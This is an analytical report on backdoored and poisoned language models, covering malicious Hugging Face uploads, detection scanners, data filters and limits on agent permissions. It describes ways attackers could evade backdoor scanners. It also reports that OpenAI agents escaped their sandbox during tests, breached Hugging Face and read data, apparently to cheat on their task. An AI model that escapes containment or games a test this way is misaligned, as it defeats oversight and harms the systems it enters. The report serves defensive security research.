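Suppose that 1 in 10,000 models has a learned backdoor, which would be about 330 on the whole site. A method that caught 90% of them would reduce the risk for a model that passed to about 1 in 100,000. For a scan that reads only templates and trailing data, $d$ is close to zero, and the risk stays at 1 in 10,000. The scan therefore gives almost no information about how common learned backdoors are. (The next section covers scanners that look for them in the weights.)

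The five models also don't show how common malicious uploads are overall, because Düzgün counted only malicious GGUF models that were online on one day. The count leaves out other file types and anything Hugging Face had already removed. File scanners also miss ordinary malware. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus software and the usual scanners for malicious model files raised no alert on the five while they were online.

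### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

A few weeks earlier, the company Pluto Security had found a larger campaign that needed no working model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes 31 malicious repositories that seven accounts had uploaded since September. Most of the downloads went to one repository, presented as a tiny test version of Alibaba's Qwen2. It contained a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process and removed any competing miners.

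The attack used the trust_remote_code setting, which allows a model's repository to supply its own Python code. Some new model designs need this because the standard software doesn't yet support them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines the practice across five hubs and treats running untrusted code during loading as a critical security concern. In the Qwen2 campaign, if a user had switched the setting on, the malicious script ran before any model loaded.

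The attacker wanted servers with powerful graphics processors, which are good for mining. Pluto estimated that the main wallet received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

Hugging Face's automatic scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, did not catch the most popular malicious repository. They checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed what the Python code did. Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts after Pluto reported them, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

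News reports about campaigns like this often mention "backdoors" because some versions of the script gave the attacker remote access to the server. They use the word in its older computer security sense, to mean a program on the machine rather than something a model has learned.

### Downloads are not deployments

The fake Qwen2 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for the most popular one. The attacker earned about $5,000 in total, or around 16 cents per download. Pluto warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers, and the small earnings suggest that far fewer servers were infected.

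Automated downloads can inflate a repository's download count, and attackers can do this deliberately. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter repository with instructions to run a script that contained password-stealing malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the copy reached 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The attacker had almost certainly inflated both figures to make the repository look trustworthy. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) says it was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories at the time.

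Even a download by a real person may cause no harm. The title of Düzgün's report refers to "2400+ Victims", but the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading one of those models did nothing by itself. Files downloaded from Mir2k before 26 November contained the Windows program but not the altered template that led users to start it. According to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. None of these reports gives the number of people who ran the command.

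Download counts can also understate the harm from a backdoored checkpoint. A company might download the checkpoint once, copy it to its own servers and build a product on it for a million customers. The hub would count one download, the same as for a hobbyist who tries the model and deletes it. To estimate the harm, an investigator would need to know who deployed the checkpoint, for what purpose and with which permissions, and hubs don't record this.

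### Did anyone alter data in the Hugging Face breach?

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face came closer than any other incident to the data people train on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the breach began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the system that processes uploads to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

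Here, "malicious" means that the attacker used the dataset to gain access to Hugging Face's servers. Nobody has suggested that the attacker intended anyone to train a model on it.

The intruder was a group of AI agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's own models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat. In the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says the agents had inferred that the site might host solutions to their test.

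Such an intruder would want to read datasets but have little reason to change them. The findings so far are consistent with this. On 16 July, three days after cutting off the agents' access, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). A more detailed reconstruction followed on 27 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it covers 17,613 actions and identifies five customer datasets that the agents accessed, whose names and files suggested a link to the test.

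The agents could probably have done more than they did. They obtained write permissions, and one of the secret stores they opened held 136 keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped and no database writes from the machines it examined. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly calls these "bounded findings", because they depend on which machines and logs the investigators reviewed.

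There is no evidence that the agents that entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July altered any hosted dataset or model, and their apparent motive makes it unlikely. The breach is still relevant to poisoning because a different intruder with the same access might have tried to edit a widely used dataset. Fine-tuners who recorded the hashes of their datasets before that date can check whether the files have changed.

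### Has anyone found a learned backdoor in use?

To show that a deployed model had a learned backdoor, an investigator would need the model's weights, a trigger that reliably activates the backdoor, and a test that rules out the chat template, the surrounding code and injected text as causes. Showing that it was an attack would also require evidence that somebody planted it. The table compares this standard with the incidents and demonstrations that people are most likely to cite.

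| Case | What the evidence supports | Evidence of a learned backdoor in use |
|---|---|---|
| Five models in the malspark scan | Altered templates, and a hidden program in two of the files | None. The scan did not test what the weights had learned |
| Fake Qwen2 repositories | Malicious Python code | None. The most popular repository contained no model |
| Hugging Face breach | Agents read data and obtained write permissions | None. Investigators found no altered model or dataset |
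| Mercor breach | Hackers may have stolen clients' training data | None. Nobody has reported a changed example |
| Backdoored coding models by Mada and Paxton-Fear | Cheap training can install a backdoor | None. The researchers tested their own models |
| Microsoft's Lazarus | Editing a few neurons can install a backdoor | None. Microsoft has not seen attackers use it |

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) work at JFrog, a security company that looks for malicious models as part of its business, and they built a backdoored agent for *Model-as-a-Trojan*. Among earlier attacks on downloadable models, they cite malicious files that investigators have found on public hubs and that run code when loaded. The backdoored language models they cite all come from research papers and demonstrations.

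They also discuss three cases in which data or requests got out of a commercial AI sandbox, an environment meant to contain a model's actions. In two, researchers used a malicious prompt or gave the system code to run. In the third, an OpenAI agent found the way out on its own while trying to complete a task. None of the cases involved tampering with the model's weights.

This is useful evidence because a company that sells protection against malicious models has every reason to mention any real case it knows of. But a literature review is not a search of incident records, and companies don't publish everything that happens to them. The evidence supports the claim that well-documented attacks on hubs have used other methods, but it can't establish that no deployed model has ever had a learned backdoor.

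### Attackers have easier methods

Training costs are too low to explain why attackers would avoid learned backdoors. Haryati and Zychlinski trained one in about three hours on a single Apple computer. They cite a demonstration by the company ProjectDiscovery, which made a backdoored model for less than $50 and reported that it responded to its trigger every time. The Qwen2 attacker's earnings, though modest, would have paid for a hundred such models.

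Malware and prompt injection have other advantages.

| | Malware in a repository | Prompt injection | Learned backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Writing or buying malware, and drawing users to the repository | Placing text where a model will read it | Getting someone to adopt the checkpoint or train on the data |
| Reliability | The program does the same thing each time, if security software doesn't stop it | Depends on whether the model obeys | Close to 100% in some demonstrations, but later training can weaken it |
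| Control after release | The attacker can often send new commands to an infected machine | The attacker can rewrite the text at any time | The attacker can't change copies that people have already downloaded |
| When it pays | As soon as the victim runs it | When a model with useful permissions reads it | When the model goes into use and meets its trigger |

The last row probably matters most. The fake Qwen2 repository made money even from people who only wanted to try a small test model, because its cryptocurrency miner started before any model loaded. A learned backdoor in that model would have earned nothing from people who never used it for real work.

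Malware is also easier for an attacker to correct than a learned backdoor. The first version of the Mir2k template looked for the model file in one folder, and the attacker replaced it the same day with a version that searched the user's whole profile. Editing a template takes minutes, while fixing a mistake in a learned backdoor requires training and testing the model again. In either case, people who have already downloaded the file keep the old version.

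Prompt injection doesn't require a hub, and it works against closed models that the attacker can't train. Haryati and Zychlinski cite work in which a single email extracted data from a commercial assistant. An injection is less reliable than a good backdoor, but an attacker can make up for this by sending thousands of emails.

Attackers can also exploit software flaws to compromise careful users without training anything. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports on one such flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for loading models. Attackers could put code in a model's configuration file, and it would run on the victim's machine even if the victim had switched trust_remote_code off.

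Many attackers use hubs only as free file storage. Early in 2026, criminals used Hugging Face to distribute Android malware through a fake antivirus app, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*. Cyber Security News describes a campaign against Vietnamese financial organisations that fetched its malware from a Hugging Face dataset repository while showing the victim a picture of a cat. At the end of November, JFrog found 3,501 fake Spaces that led Roblox players to password-stealing malware (TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*). The victims may never have used an AI model, and the Vietnamese attack could work without anyone training on the dataset.

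The order in which attackers adopted these methods also suggests that they prefer the easier ones. Pillar Security published its work on malicious templates in July 2025, and Düzgün documented real attacks with them 16 months later. Wan and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that tampered examples could poison instruction tuning. However, a template is readable text, so attacks that use one are much easier to discover, which may explain part of the difference.

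### Learned backdoors could go unseen

Investigators found the documented attacks through traces that a learned backdoor might not leave, since it puts no suspicious file on the hub. Pluto's evidence was the attacker's backup files and malicious code, and Düzgün's was templates and programs inside model files. Hugging Face noticed unusual activity in its security records.

If the hidden behaviour does appear, the victim may blame something else. If an agent reads a web page and then sends a password to an outside server, most security teams would first suspect a prompt injection. To find the real cause, they would need a record of everything the agent had read and would have to run the same weights again with the suspicious text removed. Haryati and Zychlinski's agent made this harder by carrying out its hidden task on the first turn and then answering normally. It also stayed inactive in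 ordinary chats, where it had no tool for running commands, so someone who tested it there would have seen nothing wrong.

How hard a backdoor is to detect depends on what it does. One that makes agents download ordinary malware would leave programs and network connections on many machines, and investigators might notice that all the victims used the same model. One that adds a subtle security flaw to code is much harder to identify, because programmers and models without backdoors make such mistakes too.

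The lack of a documented case is therefore stronger evidence against widespread use than against a few careful attacks. Suppose that $k$ learned backdoors are in use and that each has an independent probability $r$ of being found, recognised for what it is and made public. The probability that the public hears of none is

$$P(\text{no public case}) = (1-r)^k$$

If $r$, the chance that a given backdoor becomes known, is 5% (an illustrative figure), there is a 36% chance that 20 backdoors would all stay unknown. With 200, the chance drops below 1 in 20,000. A long period without reports would therefore be surprising if learned backdoors were common, even if each one were very hard to find, but it is only weak evidence against there being a handful. The calculation is less reassuring if many of the backdoors share a source, because investigators might miss them all for the same reason.

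The two explanations also apply to different attackers. The campaigns against users of public hubs mostly aimed to make money by stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets or by mining. Malware is an easier and better tool for that, which is probably enough to explain why criminals don't appear to use learned backdoors. This explanation is weaker for a spy who wants long-term access to one organisation, because a behaviour that survives file scans and appears only in the target's own work would be worth considerable effort. Intelligence services are also the attackers least likely to expose themselves through carelessness, such as leaving backup files in a public test account.

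This balance could change as hubs and software makers block the easier attacks. Haryati and Zychlinski argue that the field has concentrated on code that runs when a model loads, and has responded with safer file formats and scanners. If those defences succeed, criminals will have more reason to put the attack into the weights, which those defences don't cover.

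## Screening datasets and testing models for backdoors

The file scanners that hubs use can't find a backdoor in a model's weights, so fine-tuners and deployers need other checks. A fine-tuner who has the training data can look for poisoned examples before training. Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can usually only test the model, compare it with an earlier version or check who published it.

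### Guardrail models as data filters

Many data pipelines include a quality filter, but poisoned examples can pass it. In the experiment where Boisvert and colleagues misled a web-browsing teacher model, one copy of Llama-3.1-70B wrote down the goal each trace seemed to serve, and another kept only the traces that made sense for their goal. The final dataset still contained 1,242 poisoned examples. The paper doesn't report how many poisoned examples the filtering removed, so we can't tell how much it helped.

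The researchers also tried four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of poisoned traces the guardrail caught, and the second is the share of clean traces it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | Web traces edited by the attacker | Shop traces edited by the attacker | Web traces from a misled teacher | Shop traces from a misled teacher |
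|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

On the edited traces, no guardrail caught more than 8% of the poison, and in several cases a guardrail flagged clean traces more often than poisoned ones. AprielGuard did much better on the web traces from the misled teacher, probably because those contain the attacker's injected instructions in plain text. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop traces because customers in them give their addresses and card numbers. The test counted a detection only if the guardrail flagged the right step, so a fine-tuner who deleted every trace GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged would have removed more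 of the poison than its detection rate indicates, but also half of the clean shop data.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that even the best filter leaves too much poisoned data. This is convincing for the shop agent, because GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned traces, and 100 were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%. It is less clear for the web agent, where AprielGuard would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples. In a related experiment, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect and 454 gave an ASR of 99%, so the filter might have weakened the backdoor considerably.

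The shop agent also had a very steep threshold. With 80 poisoned traces the ASR was only 1%, so the paper's headline figure of over 80% success at a 2% poison rate doesn't hold for this agent. A filter that caught 69% of the 200 poisoned shop traces would have left about 61, probably too few for a working backdoor.

Filters that look for strange text can miss triggers written in natural language, which attackers have good reason to choose even if nobody filters the data. In the web experiment, a trigger that read like an ordinary accessibility note had an attack success rate of 98.2% at a poison rate of 5%, while a string of random-looking codes of the same length had a rate of 8.4%.

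### The review load

If 200 of a million examples are bad and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it will flag 9,998 good examples, however many bad ones it catches. The last column of the table assumes that the fine-tuner removes every bad example the filter flags. It uses the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted for Llama, extrapolated to a larger dataset than they tested.

| Share of bad examples caught | Examples flagged | Share of flagged examples that are bad | Bad examples left | ASR from the formula |
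|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10,004 | 0.06% | 194 | 86% |
| 70% | 10,138 | 1.4% | 60 | 86% |
| 90% | 10,178 | 1.8% | 20 | 44% |
| 95% | 10,188 | 1.9% | 10 | 4% |

Reading the flagged examples would take one person about 170 hours, or a month of work, at one minute each. If they were agent traces that took ten minutes each, it would take most of a year. Even with a filter that catches 90% of the poison, only about one in every 57 flagged examples would be bad, and tired reviewers miss some of those.

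A fine-tuner could avoid this work by deleting everything the filter flags, since losing 1% of a million examples rarely matters. The false-positive rate matters more when the filter wrongly flags mostly one kind of example. For example, if a company removed every trace containing personal details from its shop data, it would have little left for teaching its agent to handle those details.

The catch rate is the more important figure. In this example, raising it from 3% to 70% doesn't help, because the 60 poisoned examples that remain are still enough for the backdoor to work, while raising it from 90% to 95% almost disables the backdoor. But a fine-tuner can't measure the catch rate for an unknown attack, only for poisoned examples made for the test.

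### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

A deployer who has only the finished model must search for the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens, far too many to try. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) describes a scanner that makes the search manageable by extracting likely candidates from the model. The scanner relies on three signals.

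The most useful signal is that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples. If the scanner gives such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model tends to output text resembling its training data. On average, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

Triggers also change how a model processes its input. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt paid them little attention. The model's output also became more predictable. Researchers measure this with entropy,

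$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of each possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A request for a poem allows many openings, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence leaves only one.

The remaining signal is that triggers are "fuzzy". Part of a trigger often works too, so a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact one. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that substitute words could set off a backdoor.

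The scan has four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs from the model, using different settings for how randomly the model picks its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur within the largest group.
3. It cuts these into short candidates, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

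In simplified form, the score in the third step for a candidate $x$ is

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

where $A$ is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, $H$ is the entropy of the answer, and $D$ is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally have given. A real trigger lowers all three, so a low score is suspicious. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each part counts.

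The scan needs no further training and no guess about the trigger. Microsoft says it also needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but this is only partly true of the version in the paper. The researchers used different weights for the two kinds of backdoor they tested. For one kind, the final step checked whether answers to unrelated questions became alike, and for the other, whether the model wrote at least twice as much insecure code. The scan would need another measure to catch an agent that leaks files.

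### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat a fixed hostile phrase. It found a working trigger in 36 (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also trained six models to write insecure code when a trigger appeared, and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, the trigger it found looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the amount of insecure code.

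| Model with the fixed-output backdoor | Tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |

In two of the five misses, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring text. In the other three, the scanner picked out part of the hostile phrase instead of the trigger, because the model had memorised both.

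These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but they cover only two backdoors. The 41 models all had the same trigger and output, and differed only in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The six insecure-code models also shared one trigger. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how detection varies from one backdoor to another.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13.

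The poisoned data was unusually easy to memorise. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-output backdoor were poisoned, and all of those had the same response. An attacker who slipped 50 varied examples into a mixture of a million would give the model much less repeated text to memorise. It is unknown whether the scanner would still work in that case.

Microsoft acknowledges other limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss backdoors that developers insert as fingerprints to help them recognise copies of their own models.

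### Can a test on known backdoors predict real performance?

Researchers who build a detector usually also build the backdoors they test it on. Having somebody else test the detector is one way to see how much this inflates its results. BAIT, an earlier scanner, took first place in the language-model track of a US government competition, according to Li and colleagues. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models, it detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models but only 43% of the distilled Qwen ones, and performed worse overall than its developers had claimed. Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their scanner could easily show a similar drop if others tested it.

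More realistic backdoors also seem to be harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify a backdoor's trigger when they already knew the behaviour it produced. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, not arbitrary strings. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker who knows about a test can prepare for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that additional training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, whereas their method benefits from backdoors that also respond to approximate ones. Attackers may do this training even without a test in mind, because they want few accidental activations. Mada's Linux backdoor and the coding agents of Zhan and colleagues both learned from contrasting examples that lacked the trigger.

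Someone who publishes a checkpoint can also run the scan before uploading and keep only a model that passes. About one in eight of the fixed-output models escaped detection. At that rate, an attacker would need around eight attempts, which would cost about $240 at the $30 per model that Mada reported. This approach would not work equally well on every base model, since the scanner caught all 15 of the Phi models. Someone who can only contribute data can't do this, because they never see the finished model.

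The scanner is also poorly suited to some backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant result but warns that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. The scanner would probably work poorly against Lazarus, which edits a few neurons and so leaves the model little poisoned data to memorise.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, present a method better suited to triggers that are topics. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the trigger is absent from those prompts. They then test both models on 518 groups of prompts and look for the groups on which the two differ most.

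In one test, the suspect model had a backdoor triggered by users obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned the books also produced a difference about six standard deviations from the average, so an auditor could get a strong hint without guessing the trigger. When the researchers tried the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on their own backdoor, they found only weak signs of memorised data.

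Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one. With stronger settings the backdoor mostly stopped working, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide it without losing it. But in one case with milder settings, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which would satisfy many attackers. The Harry Potter prompts had dropped to 31st place among the 518 groups, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed them.

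This test covered a single backdoor in a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers deliberately placed some of the test groups near the triggers. They also note that the method helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. A deployer would therefore need several scanners for different kinds of trigger, and a clean result from all of them would still not prove that the model is safe.

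### Comparing a checkpoint with its original

If a checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy of a well-known model, a deployer can compare the two, and any difference needs an explanation. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a small change can still be easy to detect. An edit to seven neurons leaves almost every weight unchanged, so it stands out when the deployer subtracts the original weights. For a compressed version, the deployer can compress the original with the same software and settings and compare the results.

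For a fine-tuned model this no longer works, because ordinary training changes the weights too. *SilentCall* asks instead whether a suspect model has changed more than it should have. For each block of weights, the researchers use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_{w} \left| F_{\text{base}}(w) - F_{\text{tuned}}(w) \right|$$

where $F(w)$ is the share of weights in that block with a value of at most $w$. A $D$ of zero means that the two sets of values have the same distribution. The poisoned models had moved further from the base than models trained in the same way on the clean half of the data, even after the same number of training steps.

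To use this test, a defender needs to know the suspect model's training recipe and have a clean model to compare it with. A defender who could train that clean model often wouldn't need the suspect one. The test is more practical for a hub or large company that sees many models fine-tuned with the same recipe, or for a developer who can retrain after removing one doubtful data source.

Another method, Watch the Weights, subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned ones, extracts the main directions of the difference, and records how strongly normal inputs activate them. It then flags inputs whose activations fall outside the recorded range. Boisvert and colleagues found that it flagged every triggered task in their tests, but also 97% of the clean airline tasks and all the clean web tasks, so a flag barely helped distinguish triggered tasks from clean ones.

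The data used to define "normal" for the airline agent consisted mostly of general tool use, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal and raised false alarms. A deployer with a good sample of real traffic might get far fewer of them, provided the sample doesn't contain the trigger.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model may be more useful for deciding where to look for a backdoor than for passing or failing the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares several methods for doing this and adds one that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to respond to it. An auditor could then test the highest-ranked tokens. The paper presents its score as a standard for comparing methods and doesn't claim to have a working detector.

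All of this depends on knowing the true original model. Cursor's omission of Kimi from its first announcement shows that a product's users may not know which model it was built on, and a dishonest uploader could name the wrong one. Adapters are easier in this respect because they come as separate files, so a deployer can remove the adapter and see what changes.

### What signatures and records prove

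A developer can sign a checkpoint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since. A signature is stronger than a hash on the download page, because an intruder who replaces the file may be able to replace the hash too. It would help against a hijacked account or a tampered mirror, as long as the private key is stored elsewhere and users check the signature.

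Like a matching hash, a signature doesn't show that the model was safe when it was signed. A malicious uploader can sign models too, and the signatures then show only that the same person published them all.

Dataset records help a laboratory respond once tampering is discovered. If a vendor finds that one contractor submitted tampered examples, a laboratory that recorded who wrote each example can delete that contractor's work and identify every model trained on it. Without those records, it might have to discard everything the vendor has delivered.

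Even an accurate dataset record doesn't show whether the weights were edited after training. To rule out such edits, someone the deployer trusts would have to run or witness the training and keep a signed record of the inputs and the resulting checkpoint.

### Official advice and current practice

The most detailed official assessment comes from a programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, with testing by NIST. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that checking weights for statistical oddities is fast but much less effective on large models. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, though it required more computation. They consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs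 and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

Reese and colleagues also found that clean models can have "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that an attacker could exploit, so flagging a clean model isn't always just a false alarm. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold in Microsoft's test because a harmless phrase made its answers unusually alike. Nobody had planted that weakness, but a deployer might still want to know about it.

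They advise combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's provenance, filtering while the model runs, ordinary cybersecurity and monitoring for unusual behaviour. They also recommend that organisations set up a team or certification body to test AI models before using them in critical systems. They warn that removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still unsolved, so a deployer who finds one should generally replace the checkpoint if possible rather than rely on further clean training.

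NIST advises treating models as untrusted components, and DoorDash described the same approach to the House committees when discussing its use of Chinese models. One company's account of its own practice is weak evidence of how common such precautions are. Microsoft offers scanning for prominent models in its Foundry catalogue, but describes it as a defence against malware. Microsoft presents the backdoor scanner as research and groundwork for a practical tool.

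### Limiting what an agent can do

Deployers can reduce the harm from a backdoor, even without knowing whether the model has one, by limiting what the model can do. The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a backdoored model may not follow instructions to act safely.

Asking another model to approve each action is a weak safeguard. Boisvert and colleagues placed two guardrail models between their poisoned agents and the tools. For the web agent, one reduced the attack success rate from 92% to 85% and the other had no measurable benefit. Neither prevented any of the shop agent's leaks. Both judged actions with too little context, and sending a customer's details somewhere can be a normal part of that agent's job.

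Fixed rules are more dependable where the job is narrow. A shop agent's software, for example, can refuse to send data to any server that isn't on a short list. Monitoring for unexpected tool calls can also work. Haryati and Zychlinski report that it could catch the hidden calls in *SilentCall*.

Limiting what an agent can access matters as much as limiting what it can do. Suppose a shop has 50,000 customers and its agent can open any customer's record. If the agent has a backdoor, a single trigger could make it copy every record. If the shop's system gives the agent only the record of the customer it is serving, the same trigger exposes one person. An attacker would then need 50,000 separate conversations to copy every record, and somebody would probably notice.

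Agents that browse the web are harder to restrict, because they often exist to visit unfamiliar sites. In another test by Boisvert and colleagues, the backdoor succeeded 69% of the time in sending the agent to a site the attacker controlled, which required no special tool for sending data. A list of permitted sites would stop this but make the agent useless for open-ended research. A compromise is to let the agent browse freely in a session without passwords or private files, and to pass only its findings to the system that holds those passwords and files.

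Human approval is best kept for rare and serious actions, such as payments, deletions and changes to access rights. A person who has to approve 300 actions a day will soon stop reading them. The surrounding software should generate the approval request and show the exact recipient and content, because a backdoored model could describe its action misleadingly.

Permission limits are much less effective against a backdoor that works through the model's normal output. A coding agent needs permission to write code, and access rules can't distinguish a correct fix from one with a subtle flaw. The deployer can treat the agent's changes like those of an unknown outside contributor, and require security tests and a review by someone who understands the code before any change reaches customers.
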